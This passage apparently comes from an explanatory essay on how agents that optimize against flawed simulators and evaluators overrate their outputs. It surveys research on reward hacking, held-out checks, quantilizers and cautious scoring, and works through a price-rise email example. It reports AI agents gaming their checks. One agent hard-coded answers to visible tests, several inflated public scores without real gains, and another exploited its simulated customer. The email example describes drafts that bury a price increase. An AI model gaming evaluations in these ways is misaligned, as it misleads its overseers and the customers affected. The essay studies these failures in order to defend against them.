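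Real people are the most independent option, and a handful can expose a large error. In the invented case, 80% of customers would complain about the fourth draft by the time the first higher bill arrived, so the chance that three randomly chosen customers would all be content is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the company would have to wait for the bill to see the complaints, and the three customers would know about the price rise. It could instead pay outside readers to skim the email among other messages and then ask them the price. A manager who reads every line before approving the email is a less independent check, because the simulator also reads to the end.

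If real readers are scarce, they should judge the plans where their answer could change the decision. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang (2026) tested a rule of this kind on updates to automated agents. In one test with eight candidates in a driving simulation, the average loss from choosing the wrong candidate was 0.0055 with the rule, compared with 0.0435 when the accurate evaluations were spread evenly.

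### How shared errors hide the inflation

The normal model gives the cost of correlated errors. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true value of 1.77, so the simulator overrates it by 1.77 (the figures are rounded). Suppose a second evaluator is as noisy as the simulator, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Among drafts with a predicted approval of *S*, the true value averages *S*/2. The second evaluator's error averages ρ*S*/2, because a draft with a high predicted approval probably has a positive error, and the second evaluator partly shares it. The second score therefore averages

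*S*(1 + ρ)/2, which is 1.77(1 + ρ) for the winning draft.

If the second evaluator's errors are unrelated to the simulator's, its average score is 1.77, which is correct. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, its average is 2.84. The company then sees a gap of 0.71 between the two scores, only 40% of the real inflation, and may conclude that the simulator was slightly optimistic. With ρ = 1 there is no gap. A correlation of 0.6 is plausible, since Kim and colleagues measured about 0.65 between models rating résumés, though that figure is probably somewhat too high.

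A company that knew ρ could divide the visible gap by 1 − ρ to recover the true gap. But it would need the correlation for drafts that a search had selected, which comparisons on ordinary emails don't provide. The model also implies that a drop from the first score to the second is normal. The company should reject the email if its held-out score is worse than those of alternatives such as last year's email, not just because the score fell.

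An average correlation may also miss a shared blind spot, which is the more dangerous problem. Two evaluators can make unrelated errors on 999 drafts in 1,000 and both overrate the last one. In the earlier example, a search through 1,000 drafts picked a blind-spot draft as the winner 63% of the time. If a held-out check passes every ordinary winner and 5% of blind-spot winners, about 8% of the drafts that pass are blind-spot drafts. If the check shares half of the simulator's blind spots and so passes 50% of blind-spot winners, that share rises to 46%.

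### An agent that learned its simulator's habits

An experiment by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *LOGIGEN*, a system for generating practice tasks for agents, shows why the choice of evaluator matters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-32B to handle customers' requests, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They ran the training twice, changing only the customer's *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The customer was very predictable at 0.1, and its wording varied more at 1.0.

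The agent earned its reward by leaving a database in the correct state, so pleasing the customer was not enough. But it could learn how to get this particular customer to give helpful answers. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and sooner.

The researchers then tested both agents at successive stages of training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent trained at temperature 0.1 scored well throughout. With GPT-4.1, its scores rose and then fell, dropping sharply on retail tasks after a peak at around 600 to 700 training steps. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the agent trained at 0.1.

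A company that tested the first agent only with the simulated customer used in training would not have detected the problem. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a more varied simulator makes this kind of exploitation harder, and they suggest using several different models as customers. Their own main result, a 79.5% success rate on a customer-service benchmark, isn't a held-out score, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The figure may well be sound, since training used a temperature of 1.0, which held up in the experiment.

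The experiment has two limits as a guide to revision loops. First, training changed the agent's parameters over hundreds of steps, whereas a planner revising one email changes only the email. Second, GPT-4.1 is also a model, so although its scores show that the agent's skill did not transfer to another simulator, real customers might have exposed faults that both models miss.

### Public and private scores in programming

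Programming also provides evidence, because researchers can give an agent one set of tests and withhold another. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), agents spent 100 steps improving programs according to a public score. For 43 GPU programming tasks, the public score was the speed of one component on its own, and the private score was the speed of a full training run that used it. For ten other problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

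The researchers counted an attempt as reward hacking if it improved the public score without improving the private one. That happened in 73.8% of attempts on the processor tasks and 46.8% on the other tasks. The share of processor tasks with an improved public score exceeded the share with an improved private score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

These figures probably overstate deliberate exploitation. The private tests were harder by design, and a component can become faster without noticeably speeding up a long training run. The gap can also widen because the public score improves on more tasks while the private score stays the same. The practical lesson for the company is similar, though, because the public score overstated the real improvement from later steps.

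The same researchers had the model review its own history for signs of exploitation. When it did so after every improvement in the public score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the processor tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the others. Self-review is therefore a poor replacement for a private score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. The written specification already required the combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely, and longer searches did not reliably close the gap between the two.

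In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The search first produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later found a program that recognized the visible test inputs and printed stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search chose it. A held-out check would have rejected the second program, but the agent would still have needed another way to identify the first as better.

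Giving the planner better tests can improve the plan, but it doesn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out results. Zhao and colleagues added harder, combined tests to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. A company with enough real readers should therefore use some during revision and keep others for the final check.

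A held-out evaluator also has to cover what matters. Zhao and colleagues tested another compiler on *SpecBench*. Claude had written this compiler under human supervision, using an established suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected, and the established suite never tested for this. A held-out panel of customers has the same gap if the support team has to keep the email's promises, because the panel doesn't measure the effect on that team.

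### How small holdouts mislead

In Wahi's field report, the evaluator itself came from a search. Developers adjusted a judge of code quality until its scores exactly matched human scores on 12 of 15 repositories (collections of code), or 80%. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, as seems likely, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because people had scored only 15 of the repositories and a model calibrated to those people had scored the rest.

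A small holdout also gives only a rough measure of improvement. The report's best evidence that its improvements generalized comes from a set of 100 cases, with 81 available to the optimizer and 19 held out. Success rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second. But the gain on the held-out group amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the result by one. Most of the other holdouts contained four to eight cases, and the report sensibly treats them as a rough warning of problems.

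Measuring results caught failures that reading the changes did not. Across about 50 rounds of optimization, an auditor model approved six changes that then lowered the measured success rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### When a rejected plan comes back

If the check rejects the email and the planner revises and resubmits it, the check becomes part of the search, even if the planner learns only that the draft failed. A check that wrongly passes 5% of bad plans has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one of 20 independent bad plans.

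How often this leads to a bad email depends on the share of the planner's submissions that are good. In the blind-spot example, if the agent starts a new search after each rejection, the first draft to pass is bad only 8% of the time. But a planner that revises its rejected draft may stay in the blind spot. If only 1% of its submissions are good, the first to pass is bad 83% of the time, even with the same check.

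Successive revisions aren't independent, which can help or hurt. A check that can detect a buried price may reject every version of it, but a planner that learns from each rejection may find wording that gets through. Wahi's system has this weakness because its planner gets up to three attempts and remembers the auditor's objections. The field report acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may just suit the auditor.

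Guo and colleagues' sealed audit limits what the agent learns, but the agent submits to the same audit ten times. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this reuse needs its own justification, and that passing the audit doesn't prove real improvement. The audit also compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates small declines, which can add up. With a hypothetical tolerance of 5% per round, a program could finish ten rounds at about 60% of its original quality (0.95¹⁰). Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

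### The reusable holdout

Statisticians face the same difficulty when they test many ideas on one set of data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates it with a cartoon in which scientists test enough colours of jelly bean to find one that seems linked to acne. The problem is worse if analysts use the result of each test to choose the next. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a method called Thresholdout that lets analysts reuse one holdout set. The analyst has full access to a training set but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout.

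1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of people who would accept a certain draft.
2. The procedure calculates it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the procedure returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the procedure returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
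5. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, a guarantee that replacing any one person in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any answer. Because an analyst can learn so little about the individuals, the analyst can't fit a result to their peculiarities. The proof treats the training average as part of the question, so a company could replace that average with the predicted approval and use a group of real customers as the holdout set.

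The method is of limited use to that company because it can require far more people than recruiting a fresh group for each check. The paper's simplest guarantee needs at least 2*B*/(στ) people, where *B* is the budget of disagreements, σ is the average size of the noise in a reported figure and τ is the permitted error. For 20 disagreements, noise of one percentage point and a permitted error of ten points, that is 40,000 people. A standard bound for a single check with the same permitted error and 95% confidence requires 185 people, so 20 fresh groups would need only 3,700. Both bounds are cautious and smaller groups may be enough, but the comparison favours fresh groups when there are only a few dozen checks.

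Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions if few of them reveal a disagreement. *The Generic Holdout* gives the general pattern for a data set of *n* people. The data set can support exponentially many questions in *n* if the analyst fixes them all in advance, about *n* if each depends on earlier answers, and about *n*² with the reusable holdout. A revision loop that is exploiting its simulator keeps proposing drafts on which the simulator and real people disagree, so it quickly uses up Thresholdout's budget for disagreements.

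The method also assumes that the data stay the same. Records do, but a customer who has read one announcement of a price rise will remember it when reading the next. Simulated customers can forget, so the company could hold out several thousand of them. The guarantee would then cover only the difference between those customers and the larger simulated population they came from. It wouldn't cover errors that the whole population shares, which are the ones a held-out evaluator is supposed to catch.

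### What to do after a rejection

The simplest response is to discard the plan and use a fallback chosen before the search began, such as a plain email with the price in the first sentence. Sending the evaluator the second-highest-scoring draft instead counts as another submission, and that draft may have scored well because of the same blind spot in the simulator.

A company can also ask a person to decide. Someone who reads the rejected email may see that the price is hard to find, or that the evaluator misread a joke. If the planner uses that person's comments to revise the email, a different person needs to check the next version.

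If the company wants the planner to try again, it should use a new evaluator for each submission and count the attempts. With real people, this means a new group each time. Giving the same model new instructions hardly makes it a new evaluator. The company may still tell the planner why an evaluator rejected the draft, since that can lead to a better email, but that evaluator then becomes part of the simulator and can't approve the result.

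*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which agents that improve themselves may run without a human only if the old version is still available and someone has measured how reliable the check is. A sent email can't be withdrawn, so by that rule a person should approve it first. Measuring the evaluator's reliability is still worthwhile. If the evaluator catches all of 59 randomly chosen bad emails, the company can be 95% confident that the evaluator passes fewer than 5% of such emails. The company can't assume the same rate for emails found by a search unless the 59 came from similar searches.

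## Limiting revision and choosing cautiously

A final check is more dependable when fewer bad emails reach it. In the invented example with one blind-spot draft in 1,000, a search through 1,000 drafts chose one 63% of the time. A company can lower that figure by searching fewer drafts, by not always choosing the top-scoring one, or by marking down scores that look unreliable, though each of these also loses some good emails.

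### Caps on drafts and rounds

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of drafts. In the same example, where the simulator scores blind-spot drafts at +10 but their true value is −2, the best cap was about 70 drafts. That figure depends heavily on how common such drafts are.

| Drafts in the blind spot | Best cap | Expected true value at the best cap | With a cap of 10 | With a cap of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
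| 1 in 100 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 1.43 | 1.06 | 1.43 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 500 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 1.66 |

A cautious company that stops at 10 drafts loses about a quarter of the available value in the middle case and nearly half in the last. A company that allows 70 drafts ends up with one worse than a random draft in the first case. The company can't tell from the simulator's scores which case applies, because predicted approval keeps rising in all three.

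The best cap also varies between tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control model proposed up to 75 actions at a time, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors picked the best one. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. But for one group of tasks around people, the share fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. When the robot had to hand over a soda, the rate of safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers chose these cases because they showed the decline, and the soda figures come from ten attempts each.

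A cap on rounds of revision is harder to interpret, because a planner that reads criticism can get further in five rounds than in five independent drafts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gives some idea of how many runs feedback can save. It compares two methods of optimizing a model against flawed scores, reinforcement learning and a loop in which a second model reads scored examples and rewrites the first model's instructions. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model to converge, but the rewriting loop also learned to exploit the flaws.

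Planners can also try out drafts in their reasoning. If a planner compares ten openings before submitting each version, it considers 50 openings under a cap of five rounds. The simulator scores only five of them, so the other 45 add to the search only to the extent that the planner can predict the simulator's reactions. In the experiment on regulations, the planner could hardly predict them. A company that can't read the reasoning could limit the total number of tokens instead, which is crude but easy to enforce.

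Limiting the size of each edit has similar problems. Wahi points out that one edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can add up to a large change.

A cap on KL divergence does come with a guarantee. If the simulator's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, a search that moves the output by *d* nats can raise the average overestimate by at most

*M*√(*d*/2).

Wahi derives this from a standard inequality, which limits how much the average of any bounded quantity can change when the distribution moves by *d* nats. When *S* and *V* are shares of customers, the error lies between −1 and 1, so *M* is 2. Keeping the added overestimate below 0.1 would require a limit of 0.005 nats. Choosing the better of two drafts already moves the output by up to 0.19 nats, so the guarantee is too loose to help here.

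### Softer selection

The agent can also write many drafts without always choosing the highest-scoring one. In *soft best-of-n*, it picks draft *i* with probability proportional to e^(λ*S*ᵢ), where *S*ᵢ is the draft's score. With λ = 0, every draft has the same chance, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Softening helps very little in the one-in-1,000 example if the agent uses raw scores. With 1,000 drafts, the best setting is λ ≈ 0.4, which gives an expected true value of only about 0.3. The blind-spot draft scores so far above the rest that the agent can avoid it only by choosing almost at random. If the agent instead uses each draft's percentile, from 0 to 1, the blind-spot draft scores barely above the next one. Setting λ = 70 then gives an expected true value of about 1.4, roughly the same as limiting the agent to 70 drafts.

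Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant called *best-of-Poisson*. The agent draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, writes one more draft than that number, and keeps the best. Averaging the best-of-*n* density over that random number gives the density of the winner's percentile *u*:

(μ*u* + 1)e^(μ(*u* − 1)).

This rule reaches a given average percentile with a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the minimum. It offers no special protection against blind-spot drafts. With μ = 69, it generates 70 drafts on average and has a 6.8% chance of producing one, the same as best-of-70.

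All these rules have a setting to choose, which is *n*, λ or μ. HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds it as follows:

1. Collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a true rating.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Calculate from these pairs how the average true value would change with the setting.
4. Return the setting at which the average stops rising.

For soft best-of-n with a large pool, step 3 has a simple form. Let *V*(*u*) be the average true value at percentile *u*. The average true value of the selected drafts is the integral of *V*(*u*)e^(λ*u*) divided by the integral of e^(λ*u*). Its derivative with respect to λ is the covariance of true value and percentile among the selected drafts. The agent should therefore sharpen its choice by raising λ as long as the better-scoring drafts among those it currently tends to select also tend to be truly better.

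Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one request, with a proxy that was accurate except among its top-scoring responses. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ raised the average true reward by about 10% over best-of-n with around 50 or more samples. They then trained small proxy models on another model's preferences and used them to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with the right λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy conflicted with the true score from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which chooses a response at random.

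HedgeTune needs the true ratings only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking them from a judge model or a more expensive reward model, but either may share the simulator's blind spot. Human ratings can also miss the blind spot if they cover the wrong drafts. A company that rates randomly chosen drafts needs 2,995 to have a 95% chance of including one from a blind spot that covers one draft in 1,000. Without such a draft, HedgeTune would return the maximum amount of search. The company should therefore rate some of the highest-scoring drafts, where this kind of error is concentrated.

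Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection on their robot tasks with 75 candidates and 600 attempts per setting.

| Error in the physics simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Attempts with a violation, top score | Attempts with a violation, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
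| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest, and each row uses a different degree of softening. The figures may also somewhat overstate the gains, since they come from the same tasks used to find the best setting.

### Quantilizers

While working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jessica Taylor proposed a rule with a firmer guarantee. A *quantilizer* starts from an ordinary distribution of plans, such as those a person might write, ranks them by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

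The guarantee follows from the rule because each plan's probability is at most 1/*q* times what it was in the ordinary distribution. The same bound holds for any kind of plan, so if a fraction *p* of ordinary plans are bad, the quantilizer picks a bad one with probability at most *p*/*q*, however badly the simulator misjudges them. Expected harm also grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of following the ordinary distribution. No other rule with this guarantee reaches a higher expected score, because the quantilizer gives the best-scoring plans the highest probability the guarantee allows.

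In the one-in-1,000 example, the results are as follows.

| *q* | Chance of a blind-spot draft | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.52 |
| 0.001 | 100% | −2.00 |

With *q* = 0.1, the chance of a bad email is 1%, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. Best-of-10 gives the same 1%, because it also multiplies any draft's probability by at most ten, but its expected true value is only 1.06. The quantilizer has a higher expected value because it can consider more drafts, for example by writing 100 and picking at random from the top ten. The choice of *q* still matters, because at *q* = 0.001 the top fraction consists entirely of blind-spot drafts.

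The ordinary distribution matters just as much. If the planner shares the simulator's mistaken belief and buries the price in one draft out of 20, a 0.1-quantilizer may pick such a draft half the time. Drafts written in response to the simulator's comments are an even worse starting point, because the comments may have made bad drafts common. The company should therefore quantilize over drafts the planner wrote without seeing any comments.

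Repeated use also weakens the protection. If each email has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad email in 100 is 63%. If the harm comes from a combination of messages, the factors multiply, so choosing three emails separately with *q* = 0.1 can make a harmful combination up to 1,000 times as likely.

A company may want a guarantee about average true value as well as about bad drafts. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when one exists. Suppose the simulator never underrates a plan and overrates ordinary drafts by *k* on average. Then it overrates the quantilizer's choice by at most *k*/*q* on average, which is 0.2 when *k* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.1. If the simulator can also underrate plans by up to *c*, the limit rises to (*k* + (1 − *q*)*c*)/*q*, because underestimates can offset larger overestimates in the average. With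 *c* = 0.1 the limit is 1.1, which guarantees nothing when scores run from 0 to 1.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the ordinary distribution. In all three games, the quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the flawed score. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was the only game where the guarantee applied. Learning to imitate a small selection of recordings adds errors that the theory leaves out.

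A quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) present a method that instead penalizes a large average increase. They proved that when the scorer is imperfect, best-of-n eventually gets worse with more samples and their method does not. They also proved a limit on every selection rule, which means that careful selection can't fully make up for a simulator that is inaccurate about rare, good plans. Let ε be the scorer's typical (root-mean-square) error on unselected responses, and let *C* measure how much more likely a good policy makes its responses than the original model does. For any rule, there are cases where it falls short of that policy by at least ¼√(*C*ε²). With ε = 0.1 and *C* = 100, the shortfall is 0.25.

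### Scoring more cautiously

The methods so far treat all high scores alike. A company could instead discount the scores it has most reason to doubt, for example by running several simulators and lowering a draft's score when they disagree. The simulators should be different models predicting the same customer's reaction. Real customers differ, so disagreement between simulated customers isn't a sign of error.

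The usual rules are to take the mean score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread, or the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, obtain all of them from one formula,

−*t* log 𝔼[e^(−*S*/*t*)],

where 𝔼 is the average over simulators and *t* sets the degree of caution. A very large *t* gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2*t*. If four simulators score an email at 0.9 and a fifth scores it at 0.2, the mean is 0.76, the lowest score is 0.20, and *t* = 0.2 gives 0.50.

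Averaging the simulators' scores is a weak defence on its own. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how an optimizer that maximizes the mean score quickly finds responses that fool some of the scorers but not all. Suppose five simulators score a draft that exploits a blind spot, giving it +10 if they share the blind spot and −2 if they don't. The mean is positive even if only one of them shares it.

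| Simulators sharing the blind spot | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.4 | −5.0 | −2 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.2 | −1.4 | −2 |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the simulators' ordinary errors are independent, the best of 1,000 ordinary drafts has a mean score of about 3.5 and scores a little under 3 on the two cautious rules. Choosing by the mean therefore selects the bad draft when three of the five simulators share the error, while the cautious rules exclude it. When all five share the error, every rule selects the bad draft. The disagreement penalty then slightly favors it, because the simulators' scores are identical for the bad draft but vary for ordinary ones.

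The same thing happens with smaller errors. If each simulator's errors have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the mean of *m* simulators has error variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*).

With ρ = 0.6, five simulators remove 32% of the variance, and no number of them can remove more than 40%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which reward models worked better together when they differed from the start of their training than when they differed only in the last stage. Even the models that differed from the start shared some failures. The paper also describes an earlier test in which disagreement among reward models built from one language model was only weakly related to their errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee for combining unbiased scorers, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base tend to share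 mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

Another cautious rule needs only one scorer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal state on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so the researchers subtracted its prediction error from the reward model's score. A 3-billion-parameter model then made up to 512 attempts at each question from three tests. The table gives accuracy at the best number of attempts, then at 512.

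| Test | Reward model only | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder tests, though, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since typical answers followed the required format. In one example, the reward model preferred a long, wrong answer that didn't follow it.

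Penalizing unusual drafts would probably catch an email with bizarre wording. It might well miss the buried price, because an email that opens with thanks and new features looks like an ordinary newsletter. The penalty would also count against a good idea that few companies have tried.

Khattar and colleagues found a similar limit when they allowed only actions that the physics simulator predicted to be safe. With noise in the predicted positions, the number of unsafe actions that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A filter that uses the simulator's predictions can't remove these actions, because the simulator predicts no violation.

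### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A predicted outcome can look normal but still be a poor match for the planned actions. Tian and colleagues address this with a round-trip check for planners that search against a world model. They train a small network on real recordings to infer the action between two successive states. During the search, the network infers actions from the states the world model predicts, and the planner penalizes the plan if an inferred action differs from the planned one.

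On the Wall task, the world model underestimated movement by half. For example, if an action of size 2 moves the agent 4 units, the model predicts 2. In the real recordings, a movement of 2 units goes with an action of size 1, so the network infers an action of size 1 from the prediction. The mismatch with the planned action shows that the plan relies on a faulty prediction, even though the predicted picture looks ordinary.

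The world models predict one state per block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions, which the states before and after the block determine. Recovering each action separately adds a penalty for differences that don't affect the resulting state, and it did worse on Wall (0.64 against 0.76).

| Method | Success on Wall | Success on Cube |
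|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Search stopped at its best round | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full search with round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Stopping early can recover only the peak of the original search. The check can exceed that peak because it changes how the search ranks plans. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. A penalty on disagreement among five world models reached only 0.61 on Wall, perhaps because the models had learned from the same mislabelled data.

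The check doesn't make unlimited search safe. Doubling the number of rounds on Wall lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65 even with the check. The check also brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost a working plan, and on one such task success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring how often a planner loses working plans before adding the check.

#### A counterpart for messages

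The nearest equivalent for an email would be to show another model only the simulated reply and ask what the email announced. If the reply praises the new features and never mentions the price, the other model can't tell what was announced, and the draft fails. But the simulator reads the whole email, so a simulated customer may well reply that $15 seems fair. That reply matches the email, so the draft passes even though it buries the price.

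The robot check works because its network learned from real recordings, so it had correct information where the world model was wrong. A check on emails would also need real reactions. For example, if at least 15% of customers complained about every past price rise, a prediction of no complaints would look more like the reaction to a newsletter than to a price rise, so the check would flag the fourth draft. It could also flag an unusually good email, and it couldn't tell honest drafts from misleading ones with the same predicted complaint rate. Nobody seems to have tested such a check.

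People can also inspect what the loop changed. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the rewritten instructions often described the exploit in plain language, and more consistently than the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting those passages reduced the cheating and raised the true score. This was an easy case, because in most runs the rewriting model was instructed to look for exploits, and the model that deleted the passages had information about which exploit to remove. An email contains no explanation of its strategy, but comparing the first and last drafts would still show that the price had changed.

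### A procedure for the price-rise email

The company could combine several of these limits:

1. A person writes the sentence that gives the new price and its date, fixes it in the first paragraph, and lists the facts and promises the email may include. The person also writes a plain fallback email.
2. The agent shows simulated customers one rough draft. The person decides which of their questions the email should answer and adds them to the instructions.
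3. The planner writes 100 drafts independently. It sees the new instructions but none of the simulated comments.
4. Simulators built on models from three different developers score each draft, and the agent keeps the lowest of the three scores.
5. The agent picks one draft at random from the ten highest.
6. Twenty outside readers skim that draft among other messages. If at least 18 can then give the new price, the agent sends it. Otherwise the agent sends the fallback.

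Step 2 lets the company learn from the simulator without starting a revision loop. Step 5 is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. If one draft in 1,000 falls in a blind spot that all three simulators share, the agent picks such a draft 1% of the time. If the readers pass 5% of these bad drafts and all the others, about one in 2,000 of the drafts that pass is bad. If one draft in 20 is bad instead, the agent may pick a bad draft half the time. About 5% of the drafts that pass are then bad, and the company sends its fallback nearly half the time.

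The factor of ten in step 5 is arithmetic and needs no calibration, but the company would need to calibrate the rate of bad drafts, because that rate determines whether choosing from the top tenth is reasonable. It would also need real reactions to find out whether the lowest of three scores ranks drafts better than a single simulator's score does.

The pass mark in step 6 is based partly on arithmetic. An email has a 92% chance of passing if 95% of readers notice its price, but only a 4% chance if 70% do. How closely noticing the price predicts later complaints would have to be tested with real customers.

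A company that announces one price rise a year can't estimate a rate of one bad draft in 1,000. It would be safer to assume that bad drafts are more common and pick from a larger share of the top-ranked drafts. If one draft in 20 is bad, picking at random from the top half instead of the top tenth keeps the chance of choosing a bad one to at most 10%.
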